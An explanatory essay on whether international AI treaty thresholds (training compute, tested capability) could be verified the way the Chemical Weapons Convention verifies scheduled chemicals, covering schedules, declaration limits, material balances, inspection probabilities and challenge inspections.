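# Can AI capability thresholds be verified the way scheduled chemicals are?

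## What it takes to verify a threshold

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, governments report what certain chemical plants make and store, and international inspectors visit some of those plants to check. An inspector who doubts a figure can weigh a drum, test a sample of its contents and compare both results with the paperwork. A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would also need checking, and the natural place to send inspectors would be a data centre, a building that holds thousands of computer chips. It is less clear what they would measure there. They could count the chips, but a treaty would more likely concern the AI systems made with them, or what those systems can do.

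### The two treaties

The CWC came into force on 29 April 1997 and is run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW counts 193 member states and reports that all declared stockpiles have been destroyed. The treaty bans any toxic chemical held for use as a weapon, but routine inspections are based on three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. States must declare their dealings in the listed chemicals. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that inspectors then visit the facilities concerned to check that the declarations are "complete and accurate". These visits are cooperative rather than investigative. A member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, declared or not. Chlorine is not on any of the Schedules, although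 industry uses it worldwide and attackers have used it as a weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological and toxin weapons but has no inspectorate. CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, notes that it lacks formal verification arrangements, but that biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century in the way many commentators feared. So a treaty without inspectors can still be worth having. The BWC's members are still discussing whether to add inspectors. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a working group whose remit includes compliance and verification met in August 2026 and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. Progress has been slow, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes procedural deadlock at the end of the group's 2025 sessions.

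### What there is to inspect in AI

The AI models that worry governments are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which start out more or less random. A program gives the model a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the predictions are good and the model has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and technique. Developers usually then train it further by rewarding useful answers or successful work.

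Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total used in the whole training process. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of text fragments (words or parts of words) it is trained on, then by six. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These operations run on specialised chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts a project as large-scale if it uses thousands of high-end chips over several months.

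The finished weights are stored in a file. At two bytes per weight, the file in this example would take up 200 gigabytes, and anyone with a copy and enough chips could run or alter the model. Running it takes additional computation, called inference compute.

Developers and outside testers use capability evaluations to measure what the model can do, which can't be determined from the size of the file or the number of operations. They may set the model a task and score the result, or give the task to two groups of novices, one with the model's help and one without, and compare how far each group gets. A treaty could use the results to trigger stricter rules. One example from Baker and colleagues is a rule requiring developers to test their most advanced models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale release.

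### Definition, threshold and verification

People who argue about AI thresholds often conflate three things: defining what a rule covers, setting the limit, and measuring compliance. A speed limit, for example, requires a legal definition of a motor vehicle, a number such as 50 kilometres an hour, and a camera that measures speed. The police can't enforce the limit on electric scooters if the definition leaves them out, however good the camera, and they can't enforce even a carefully drafted law without a camera. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, uses "verification" only for the measuring step, which it describes as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties are complying.

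A bad definition can ruin verification even when cameras are in place. UNIDIR lists clear definitions among the keys to successful verification because ambiguity undermines confidence and creates opportunities to cheat. Negotiators short of time sometimes leave the details for later, which may save the treaty but then damage its implementation. In the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a panel of government experts recommended that, where circumstances allow, states define their obligations so that effective verification is possible. Where it is not possible, the panel thought states might go ahead with an agreement by other means.

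Even if an inspector establishes beyond doubt that a developer used fewer than the permitted number of operations, the model might still be dangerous, because the limit may be in the wrong place. Baker and colleagues treat where to set the limit as an unsolved problem and consider only how to check compliance with whatever technical rule states choose.

Thresholds also tend to be harder to verify than bans. A single weapon proves a violation of an outright ban, but to check a limit, inspectors have to find the weapons and count them. UNIDIR cites this as one reason American and Soviet negotiators in 1987 settled on zero intermediate-range missiles instead of a small permitted number. Chemicals with peaceful uses could not simply be banned, and nobody can keep track of every chemical that might go into a weapon. So the CWC's negotiators divided the chemicals of concern among the Schedules,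 each with a different level of verification.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration may misstate what is there or leave something out. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states use their civil nuclear material for peaceful purposes, describes its task as verifying both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations (IAEA, 2013). It seeks credible assurance that nobody has diverted declared material to weapons and that there are no undeclared nuclear activities.

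An inspector can check a declaration's correctness by visiting the places it lists, but has no such list for checking its completeness. The IAEA historically began with correctness. According to an article in its bulletin, nobody can deal effectively with completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned, and a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

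Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that nuclear inspections focused on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite being inspected. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency began reforms that led to a model agreement with wider powers in 1997. Baker finds no known major failure in the stronger system, though the record would not include a secret programme that nobody discovered.

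The OPCW's phrase "complete and accurate" covers the same two ideas, but a routine chemical inspection takes place at a declared facility and can find omissions only there. For AI, Baker and colleagues divide each idea into two checks. To establish correctness, a verifier checks that the declared computing took place as described and that the resulting models and data have the properties the rules require. To establish completeness, the verifier checks that the declarations cover all large-scale work at known data centres and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will presumably choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false training record nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in ten, the chance of catching a determined cheat is roughly one in ten.

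### Missed violations and false alarms

Inspectors can miss a violation or accuse someone who hasn't committed one. With a given instrument, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

In a plant's material balance, everything that came in or was made there should equal everything used, shipped or still in store. Because every measurement has some error, the two sides hardly ever match exactly, and inspectors have to decide how large a gap is suspicious. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), they generally set the probability of a false alarm in advance at a small value, such as 1 per cent. How many real losses they then miss depends on how well they can measure.

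Suppose 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, and the error in the whole material balance follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out the possibility of a nuclear explosive. A test for losses with a 1 per cent false alarm rate triggers at about 4.7 kilograms and detects this loss about 95 times in 100. If the standard deviation doubles to 4 kilograms and the false alarm rate stays the same, the trigger rises to 9.3 kilograms and the test detects the same loss only about 37 times in 100.

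Inspectors can also miss something because they seldom check every item and rely on a sample instead. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. If 5 drums in a store of 100 had false contents, an inspector would have to open 5 drums at random to reach 20 per cent, 13 to reach 50 per cent and 37 to reach 90 per cent. Those figures assume that the test identifies every bad drum the inspector opens.

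A one-in-five chance of detection may be enough to deter a government, since the government cannot know which drums the inspector will pick. UNIDIR holds that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary. It proposes judging a system by whether it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. The IAEA decides how soon it must detect a diversion using estimates of how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into weapon components, which range from about a week to about a year depending on the material. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to very large computing projects partly because small violations may be hard to tell from noise with methods that rely on sampling and approximation.

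### The argument from analogy

The case for inspecting AI in the way that inspectors check chemicals usually takes the form of a loose comparison. With its premises written out, it runs as follows:

1. Inspectors can verify a threshold if it meets five conditions: identity, measurement, accounting, detection of undeclared activity, and timely updating.
2. Scheduled chemicals, the ones on the CWC's lists, meet these conditions well enough.
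3. Some property of AI systems meets them well enough too.
4. Inspectors can therefore verify a threshold for AI in the same way.

Identity means that inspectors can tell the controlled item from harmless ones by a property they can observe. For example, several countries tax diesel for farm machinery less than diesel for cars, although the fuel is much the same. The authorities dye the lower-taxed diesel, so an officer at the roadside can dip a tank and check the colour. Goods with both peaceful and military uses are hard to verify without a marker. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' panel reported that violations involving such goods may escape detection or be impossible to confirm as illicit.

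Measurement means that anyone who measures the property again gets the same result. A kitchen scale shows the same weight for a bag of flour no matter who uses it. Two people who taste the same curry can honestly disagree about how hot it is, so a legal limit on hotness would need a more reliable test than taste.

Accounting requires stocks and flows to add up. A pub landlord who suspects the staff of stealing compares deliveries with till receipts and the bottles on the shelf. The method works because a bottle that has left the pub is no longer on the shelf.

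A threshold can be verified only if undeclared activity leaves traces that outsiders can detect. A town can enforce dog licences much more easily than goldfish licences, for example, because neighbours can hear dogs bark and see them being walked.

A threshold has to be updated faster than people find ways around it. If pupils respond to a school's phone ban by wearing smartwatches, the head teacher can change the rule within days, but adding smartwatches to an international treaty's list of forbidden devices would probably take several years.

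The argument can be challenged at several points. Its claim about chemicals depends on the words "well enough", which are open to dispute because the inspection record includes chlorine attacks. The claim about AI needs only one property to succeed, so if training compute fails, tested capability or autonomy (how far a system can act without human direction) might still work. But that property has to meet all five conditions, so an advocate cannot use one property to meet the identity condition and another to meet the accounting condition.

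The conditions also leave out politics. UNIDIR says that verification cannot replace enforcement, and inspections can happen only if states want them. Baker sees similarities between nuclear and AI verification, including the need to protect secrets and track dual-use items across a whole country, but judged in 2023 that states would probably accept less costly checks for AI because AI security ranked lower among their concerns. That ranking can change, and companies' objections can fade. UNIDIR reports, for example, that the chemical industry's fears about inspectors before the CWC did not come true.

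## How chemicals are scheduled, counted and declared

Whether scheduled chemicals meet the five conditions depends on how a chemical gets onto a Schedule and how much of it a factory can handle before somebody has to report it. The OPCW publishes both sets of rules with the text of the CWC. The annex on chemicals contains the three Schedules and the guidelines for drawing them up, and the annex on verification contains the quantities that trigger reporting.

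### What puts a chemical on a Schedule

Under the guidelines, a chemical's schedule depends on whether it has been a weapon or is toxic enough to be one, how close it is to a finished weapon agent, and how much of it industry makes for ordinary purposes. Closeness matters because the Schedules also cover precursors, chemicals used to make other chemicals.

Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a high potential for use in weapons and "little or no use" for anything else. The case for listing a chemical is stronger if it has a history as a weapon, is toxic enough to kill or incapacitate, is closely related in structure to a chemical already on Schedule 1, or is used in the last stage of producing one. The list includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, the mustard gases, and two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

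Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists three toxic chemicals and part B lists precursors. Schedule 3 also lists toxic chemicals and precursors, but ones that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. The wording on toxicity weakens from one Schedule to the next. A Schedule 1 chemical has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon, while the verb is "could" for Schedule 2 and "might" for Schedule 3.

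A chemical's schedule depends on its civilian uses as well as its danger. Armies used both mustard gas and phosgene in the First World War, and the Schedule 1 guidelines mention past use as a weapon. But only mustard gas, which has hardly any civilian use, is on Schedule 1. Phosgene is a raw material for plastics and is on Schedule 3, so a plant can make up to 30 tonnes of it a year without declaring it.

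The guidelines list considerations without weights or a pass mark, so two governments could read them carefully and still disagree about a borderline chemical. But they argue about that when they draw up the list. An inspector at a plant only has to judge whether a substance is on the list, not whether it is dangerous enough to control. This is a large part of why chemicals do well on the identity condition.

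Many entries name a single substance, such as phosgene, and give its registry number (75-44-5) from the Chemical Abstracts Service, which catalogues known chemicals. Other entries cover a whole family. They fix part of the molecule and list the groups of atoms that can fill the remaining positions, and every combination counts as listed unless the text exempts it by name. One family of precursors in Schedule 2, for example, has two open positions and four small carbon groups that can go in either. Four combinations use the same group twice and six use two different groups, which makes ten chemicals, not counting their salts. The text exempts two of them, leaving eight. It gives no reason, but presumably the two are exempt because they have substantial civilian markets.

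Another Schedule 2 family has no fixed number of members. It includes any chemical with a phosphorus atom bonded to one small carbon group and to no other carbon, except Schedule 1 chemicals and one exempted insecticide. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, a guide for governments that the organisation revised in 2022, confirms that the structure of the rest of the molecule makes no difference. A chemist can therefore tell whether a new substance belongs to the family, even if nobody had made it when diplomats wrote the treaty. Family entries reduce the need to update the schedules, although states have still had to add to Schedule 1.

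### The quantities

Each category has its own limits, which range from grams to hundreds of tonnes. All the figures below are for one calendar year.

| Category | Activity counted | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, a state's single small-scale facility | Production and all other handling | Any amount, within a national ceiling of 1 tonne | Always possible |
| Schedule 1, other approved facilities | Production and all other handling | Required; production limited to 10 kg each | Always possible |
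| Schedule 1, research, medical and pharmaceutical laboratories | Production | None if below 100 g | None if below 100 g |
| Schedule 2 part A, BZ only | Production, processing or consumption | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg |
| Schedule 2 part A, others | Production, processing or consumption | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 part B | Production, processing or consumption | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes |
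| Schedule 3 | Production | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | Above 200 tonnes across the site | Above 200 tonnes across the site |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Production by synthesis | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical in one plant | Above 200 tonnes of one chemical in one plant |

The treaty marks BZ, an incapacitating agent, with an asterisk and treats it more strictly than the other chemicals in its schedule. A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined at any time, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne of them in a year.

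Schedules 2 and 3 each have a declaration threshold and a higher inspection threshold. Plants between the two report to the OPCW but receive no routine visits. *Thresholds*, a guidance page from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes the inspection threshold as "generally 10 times" the declaration threshold. The ratio is exactly ten for Schedule 2 and a little under seven for Schedule 3. One effect of the gap is that cheap reporting covers many more plants than expensive inspection.

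Whether a factory must declare a chemical depends on what it does with the chemical as well as on the quantity. Under the treaty, production means forming a chemical by a reaction, processing means a physical operation such as purifying or diluting it, and consumption means converting it into another chemical. Schedule 2 declarations cover all three, so a factory that only uses a precursor has to report it. Schedule 3 declarations cover only production, so a factory that buys and uses 1,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical does not have to declare that use.

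Many industrial chemicals come as solutions or blends, and only the weight of the chemical itself counts. In the OPCW handbook's example, a site that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution of a Schedule 2 part B chemical should report 7.80 tonnes. States don't have to declare mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 or Schedule 2 part B chemical. For Schedule 2 part A chemicals the cut-off is 1 per cent, and mixtures between 1 and 10 per cent are also exempt if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold. The treaty bases these exemptions on the total weight and how easily someone could recover the chemical. A fixed percentage is a crude way to express that, because under the 30 per cent cut-off, 100 tonnes of a 31 per cent solution counts as 31 tonnes while the same amount of a 30 per cent solution doesn't count at all.

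The last two rows of the table cover chemicals that are not on any list. The treaty defines a "discrete organic chemical" as almost any carbon compound with its own name and structure. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms expecting inspectors, explains that these sites are relevant because they can make many different chemicals. The concern is the equipment rather than the particular chemical, and tonnage is a rough way of finding that equipment. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, and the definition leaves out polymers.

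Such a broad category is harder to apply than a list of names. According to the OPCW, some companies that only blend ingredients bought elsewhere have declared themselves as producers, and others have declared sulfuric acid, which is not organic because it contains no carbon. Such mistakes have caused a large share of the unnecessary inspections at these sites. An OPCW working group on verification also found that member states declare these sites inconsistently.

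### What a Schedule 2 declaration contains

Companies send their figures to a government office called the National Authority, which passes them on to the OPCW. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the state declares what its plants expect to do at least 60 days before the year begins, and what they did within 90 days after it ends. If a plant later adds another Schedule 2 chemical to its plans or raises its expected output, the state must report the change at least five days before the new activity starts.

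The declaration has three parts. The first gives the site's name, owner or operator, address and precise location, and the number of Schedule 3 plants it also contains. The second describes each Schedule 2 plant on the site, meaning a particular building or production unit. It gives the plant's main activities, whether it produces, processes or consumes the chemical, and whether the equipment is used only for that work or for other work too. If the plant produces the chemical, the declaration must also give its capacity, the amount it could make in a year if it made nothing else. An inspector can then compare the plant's actual output with its capacity.

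The third layer covers each chemical separately, starting with its name, any trade name used on the site, its structural formula and its registry number. The declaration on past activity then gives the total amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. The declaration on planned activity gives expected production, processing and consumption, with the periods of the year for each, preferably to within three months.

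Both declarations must state the chemical's purposes. If the site processes or consumes the chemical itself, the declaration specifies the types of product that result. If the site sells the chemical within the country, the declaration identifies the buyer as another manufacturer, a trader or someone else, and gives the final product types "if possible". For direct exports, it lists the countries. The site must describe any other purpose. One chemical in part A is mostly an unwanted by-product of making certain plastics, and the OPCW's handbook suggests that a plant could declare the destruction of this chemical as an "other" purpose.

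The plant states these purposes itself, and the quantities give an inspector some way to test them. A site that claims to use a precursor to make ink should have about the right amount of ink, or customers for it.

### A plant at 4 tonnes and at 12

Suppose a factory makes an additive for paint and uses 4 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 part B precursor. It consumes more than 1 tonne, so its government must declare the site. It consumes less than 10 tonnes, so the OPCW cannot choose it for a routine Schedule 2 inspection. (Another member state could still request a challenge inspection, as it could for any site.)

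If orders increase and the factory expects to use 12 tonnes next year, its government reports this in the declaration of planned activity, and the forecast alone makes the site open to inspection. If demand then falls and the factory goes back to 4 tonnes, the site remains open to inspection for another three years, because the threshold applies to any of the previous three calendar years as well as the next one. Only the weight of the precursor itself counts, so 12 tonnes of the 65 per cent solution in the handbook's example would count as 7.80 tonnes, and the site would stay below the inspection threshold.

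The threshold applies to each plant individually. In its handbook, the OPCW asks governments to identify any site whose plants exceed the inspection threshold together, although none does so alone. Chemical negotiators have not found a counting rule that needs no qualifications, and anyone drafting a limit for a data centre would face the same kind of choice, between counting by machine, by building or by owner.

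### Balancing the account

Once the factory is open to inspection, its material balance has to add up, just as the pub landlord's stock does.

The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) include a table for this purpose, with a row for each flow and separate columns for declared and verified amounts. The declared columns for stocks, domestic purchases and domestic transfers are marked as not applicable, because the treaty does not require the plant to declare those quantities. With invented figures, the account for the factory's 12-tonne year might look like this:

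| Item | Tonnes | Quantity in the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 1.50 | No |
| Bought within the country | 9.00 | No |
| Imported directly | 4.00 | Yes |
| Produced | 0.00 | Yes |
| Total to account for | 14.50 | |
| Consumed in making the additive | 12.00 | Yes |
| Sold within the country | 0.40 | No |
| Exported directly | 0.00 | Yes |
| Waste and losses | 0.10 | No |
| Stock that should remain on 31 December | 2.00 | No |

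An official in The Hague who had only the declaration would see 4 tonnes arriving and 12 tonnes being used to make paint additive, and could not tell where the other 8 came from. Accounting for them requires the factory's own records. The UK government's guide tells firms to expect inspectors to look at invoices, delivery notes, stock counts and production records, and at waste sent off the site.

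Inspectors then compare the 2.00 tonnes with what is in the store. If they find 1.98 tonnes, the missing 20 kilograms are probably residue in pipes or the result of an imprecise scale, since an error of half a per cent on 14.5 tonnes would be about 73 kilograms. If they find 1.60 tonnes, the missing 400 kilograms are far more than that, and somebody has to explain them. Inspectors can't tell from the balance alone whether the cause was an unrecorded sale, a spill, a clerical mistake or something else.

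A plant could try to hide a loss of precursor by overstating consumption, but the amount of product limits how much it can overstate. If each tonne of additive needs half a tonne of precursor, a plant that reports consuming 12 tonnes of precursor should have produced 24 tonnes of additive. If the sales ledger and the warehouse account for only 20 tonnes, the plant can have used only about 10 tonnes of precursor and must explain the other 2. To hide the discrepancy, it would also have to falsify its product records, and perhaps its customers' records.

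When the records are too poor for a balance, inspectors can enter an "uncertainty" in their report. The UK government says these entries are very rare and are a sign to other member states that the country is not complying. A British firm that fails to keep adequate records can also be prosecuted.

The method becomes less sensitive as plants get bigger. If the error stays at half a per cent, the figure for a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical could be out by 50 tonnes, which is more than the 30 tonnes at which a plant must declare itself. Schedule 3 declarations are also much coarser, with production given in broad ranges such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. The treaty therefore sets different aims for the two schedules. Inspectors at Schedule 2 plants verify that nobody has diverted the chemical to prohibited activities, while their stated aims at Schedule 3 plants are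 to check that the plant is consistent with its declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present.

A balance for one factory also covers only that factory. In the example, 0.40 tonnes went to a buyer in the same country. That buyer has to declare its own activity only if it uses more than 1 tonne of the precursor a year. Otherwise, the declarations don't show what happened to the 0.40 tonnes.

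States must declare national totals for each scheduled chemical, including how much they traded with each country, and the OPCW compares one state's declared exports with the other's declared imports. The OPCW calls mismatches a major and long-standing issue. Some countries lack laws that would let them collect the data, some traders have never heard of the rules, and customs officers may treat mixtures differently. If a shipment leaves in late December and arrives in January, the two states record it in different years. To reduce discrepancies, states agreed on voluntary definitions of "import" and "export" in 2008, more than a decade after the treaty came into force. So the accounting condition holds fairly well inside a medium-sized plant and less well between countries.

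### Quantity as a proxy for danger

These rules all measure chemicals by weight, although the concern is how dangerous the chemicals are. The treaty gives no reason for setting the threshold at 30 tonnes rather than 20 or 50, but its structure suggests why quantity can be a reasonable proxy for danger.

The harm that a given chemical can do grows roughly with its quantity. Two tonnes will fill about twice as many shells as one tonne, and a tonne that has been used is gone. A kilogram of nerve agent is more dangerous than a kilogram of a paint ingredient, so the Schedules give each class its own limit. The declaration threshold is 1 kilogram for BZ and 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, which is 30,000 times as much. Time alone doesn't make these limits out of date, because a chemical such as phosgene is as poisonous now as it was in 1997.

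Besides danger, the thresholds reflect the market for a chemical, as the treatment of phosgene shows, and the burden of paperwork. In 2002 member states introduced minimum quantities for their national totals, partly so that nobody would have to report a few grams made for research.

Whether the Schedule 2 limits are low enough depends on whose weapons the treaty is trying to prevent. An army needs a great deal of a chemical to use it on a battlefield, so a plant that supplies the army will probably cross a threshold measured in tonnes. A small group that wants to kill a few people needs much less. The limits look reasonable by UNIDIR's standard, which is that a system should detect militarily significant violations in time, but they would be far too high to protect against murder or terrorism.

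Schedule 1 is the hardest case because its chemicals are dangerous in small amounts, and the treaty relies much less on quantity for them. A state can have these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and only in amounts that those purposes justify. It must approve the facilities that make more than 100 grams a year. At the main one, no reaction vessel can hold more than 100 litres, and the equipment cannot be set up for continuous production. Declared facilities can be inspected however small the amounts they handle. States must also give notice of every transfer between countries, whatever the amount. When they relaxed this rule for medical shipments of 5 milligrams of saxitoxin or less, they removed only the 30-day waiting period.

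The exemption for laboratories is harder to defend on these grounds. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare its production and isn't routinely inspected. A hundred grams is trivial as a military stockpile but far more than it takes to kill someone. The exemption makes sense as a concession to medical research, and the restriction on purposes and the national ceiling of 1 tonne still apply. But the OPCW can't count undeclared production toward that ceiling, so it depends on each government to enforce the rules in these laboratories.

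## What chemical inspectors can establish on site

Suppose the paint additive factory from the 12-tonne example is in Britain and the OPCW picks it for a routine inspection. According to the UK government, an algorithm selects each site, taking into account the risk suggested by its declarations and when it was last inspected. Schedule 2 sites in the UK have been inspected every three to four years on average.

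### From notice to report

The National Authority phones the factory as soon as the OPCW gives notice, which must be at least 48 hours before the inspectors arrive. A team of two to four usually comes. British officials meet them at the airport and check their equipment against an approved list and their mandate, which states what they are there to verify. At a Schedule 2 site they have three aims:

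- to confirm that the site is not producing any Schedule 1 chemical
- to check that the amounts it produced, processed or consumed match its declarations
- to check that nobody has diverted the Schedule 2 chemical to a prohibited purpose.

Declarations don't describe how a plant makes its products, so inspectors arrive knowing little about the factory. The visit therefore starts with a briefing of up to three hours on the site's history and layout, the basis for its declared figures, and any other scheduled chemicals it keeps. After a first visit to a Schedule 2 site, the treaty requires the OPCW and the government to conclude a facility agreement, unless both agree that the site doesn't need one. The agreement sets the frequency and procedures of later inspections.

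The inspectors then tour the site and agree a plan with their hosts. They can ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and disused plants, and they often ask to see the first-aid room. The UK government advises firms to expect questions about air filters, gas detectors and the medicines they stock. Presumably inspectors ask about these because a site secretly handling nerve agents would need better protection than one handling only a paint additive.

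The inspectors then go through the original records for the previous three calendar years and work out the material balance. This works well for the second and third aims but is less useful for the first, because anyone making a nerve agent would leave it out of the production log.

Sampling gives inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on the factory's records. Site staff take a sample while the inspectors watch, and the inspectors test it for scheduled chemicals, preferably on site with their own equipment. But inspectors use sampling only occasionally, and a clean sample shows only that the chemical was absent from the place where staff took it.

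Factories also have secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. Under managed access, staff can cover equipment, remove unrelated papers, log off computers or limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. They can also let the inspectors choose one building or one filing cabinet and see only that. This protects most of the site's secrets, yet a firm with something to hide can't be sure what the inspectors will choose. The factory must still demonstrate compliance, and the UK government warns that routine use of these measures arouses suspicion. Before the inspectors leave, officials check that the hard drives in the team's computers are blank and that the team takes no documents without the site's consent.

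Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors write a preliminary report, which the factory and the National Authority can try to correct. Small errors, such as an out-of-date company name, are common, and the factory usually fixes them in its next declaration. An undeclared plant or a badly wrong quantity is an "issue requiring further attention", and the government has to submit a corrected declaration. An "uncertainty" is more serious, and inspectors can report one if records are poor or if they don't get enough access to rule out Schedule 1 production.

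An operator with two days' notice could move some drums or clean a vessel, but would find it much harder to rewrite three years of accounts so that they still matched its customers' accounts. A routine inspection therefore provides good evidence about quantities but weaker evidence that something was never on the site.

### The chance of a visit

Inspections at other kinds of site follow the same pattern, with different notice and time limits. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) counts 200 industry inspections in 2025, across 39 countries:

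| Type of site | Minimum notice | Maximum inspection time | Past calendar years checked | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before arrival in the country | No limit | 3 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours | 3 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 1 | 10 |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours | 1 | 130 |

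The Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) describes 241 inspections a year as the established practice before the COVID-19 pandemic. Member states approved 210 for 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027, according to an OPCW budget decision (2025). But in March 2026 the director-general warned that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might make the 2026 plan unachievable.

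A plant's chance of being inspected depends on how many others are on the list. If inspectors choose k plants a year at random from a list of N, the probability that a particular plant is not visited in a given year is 1 − k/N. Its chance of at least one visit within t years is therefore 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵗ.

British figures can stand in for N and k. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists 66 organisations that declared production of unscheduled organic chemicals in 2025, and three inspections at such sites. At that rate, the chance of a visit is 4.5 per cent in one year, 21 per cent in five and 37 per cent in ten, and it reaches 50 per cent after about 15 years. The true figure for an inspectable plant is somewhat higher, because some of the 66 were probably below the inspection threshold. There were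 also fewer inspections than usual in 2025. At the 2016 to 2025 average of four inspections a year among about 77 declarers, the ten-year chance is 41 per cent.

By contrast, inspectors visit each Schedule 2 plant every three to four years on average. The chance of a visit in any one year is therefore between a quarter and a third, and the chance of at least one visit in five years is between 76 and 87 per cent.

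The formula gives every plant the same chance of inspection, regardless of past visits. The OPCW's algorithm accounts for past visits and differences between plants, so these percentages are averages. A plant that has just been inspected probably won't be inspected again for a while, and one with a worrying declaration is likely to be inspected sooner.

The chance of catching a false record also depends on how many years of records inspectors check. If a Schedule 2 plant falsifies its figures for one year, those figures remain open to inspection for the next three, and the chance of a visit in that time is between 58 and 70 per cent. At a plant that makes unscheduled chemicals, inspectors check only the previous calendar year's records and the current year's to date. If such a plant falsified a single year, the chance of a visit while those records were open to inspection might be little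 more than the chance in any one year, or about 5 per cent. Inspectors who visit may also miss the falsehood. If they noticed it only half the time, the yearly chance of detection at either plant would be half the yearly chance of a visit.

Random selection therefore gives a Schedule 2 manufacturer good reason not to divert chemicals for years. It is a much weaker deterrent to a brief violation at one of the many plants that make unscheduled chemicals. Raising the number of inspections from 200 back to 241 would help only a little. If the increase were spread evenly, the ten-year chance in the British example would rise from 37 to 43 per cent.

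Inspectors never make routine visits to undeclared plants, and the list of declared plants depends on governments filing their declarations. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 72 member states met the deadline for declaring their 2025 activities, six of them with nothing to report. The year before, 21 states with something to report were late. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 arrived almost a year after the deadline. Late declarations are usually no sign of a weapons programme, but they leave the OPCW choosing inspection sites from an incomplete or outdated list.

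### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The CWC provides for challenge inspections of suspicious sites that are missing from the list. The inspected state gets only 12 hours' notice, and a larger team can work around the clock for up to 84 hours. The accused state can't easily block an inspection, because stopping a request takes a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 member states.

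No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the UK government and others have held practice exercises with the OPCW. A government has several reasons to hesitate. It would be publicly accusing another state of breaking the treaty, and having to name a site might expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the evidence had been moved, the accused state would look innocent and the accuser foolish. The accused state might also respond by requesting an inspection of its accuser.

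Governments also have less confrontational options. Ukraine has asked the OPCW for technical help, and over three visits OPCW experts confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot control agent that the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. The states involved in a dispute over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war have exchanged views under the treaty's consultation procedure. The director-general told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the OPCW's staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such cases, and that nobody had made a sufficiently substantiated request for further action.

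Members have never used challenge inspections, though they have probably had serious reason to. Syria's declaration, for example, was in doubt for more than a decade.

### The Syrian declaration

Syria joined the CWC in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. An Executive Council decision and a UN Security Council resolution gave the OPCW a special mandate there, so it did not have to rely on routine inspections.

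The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

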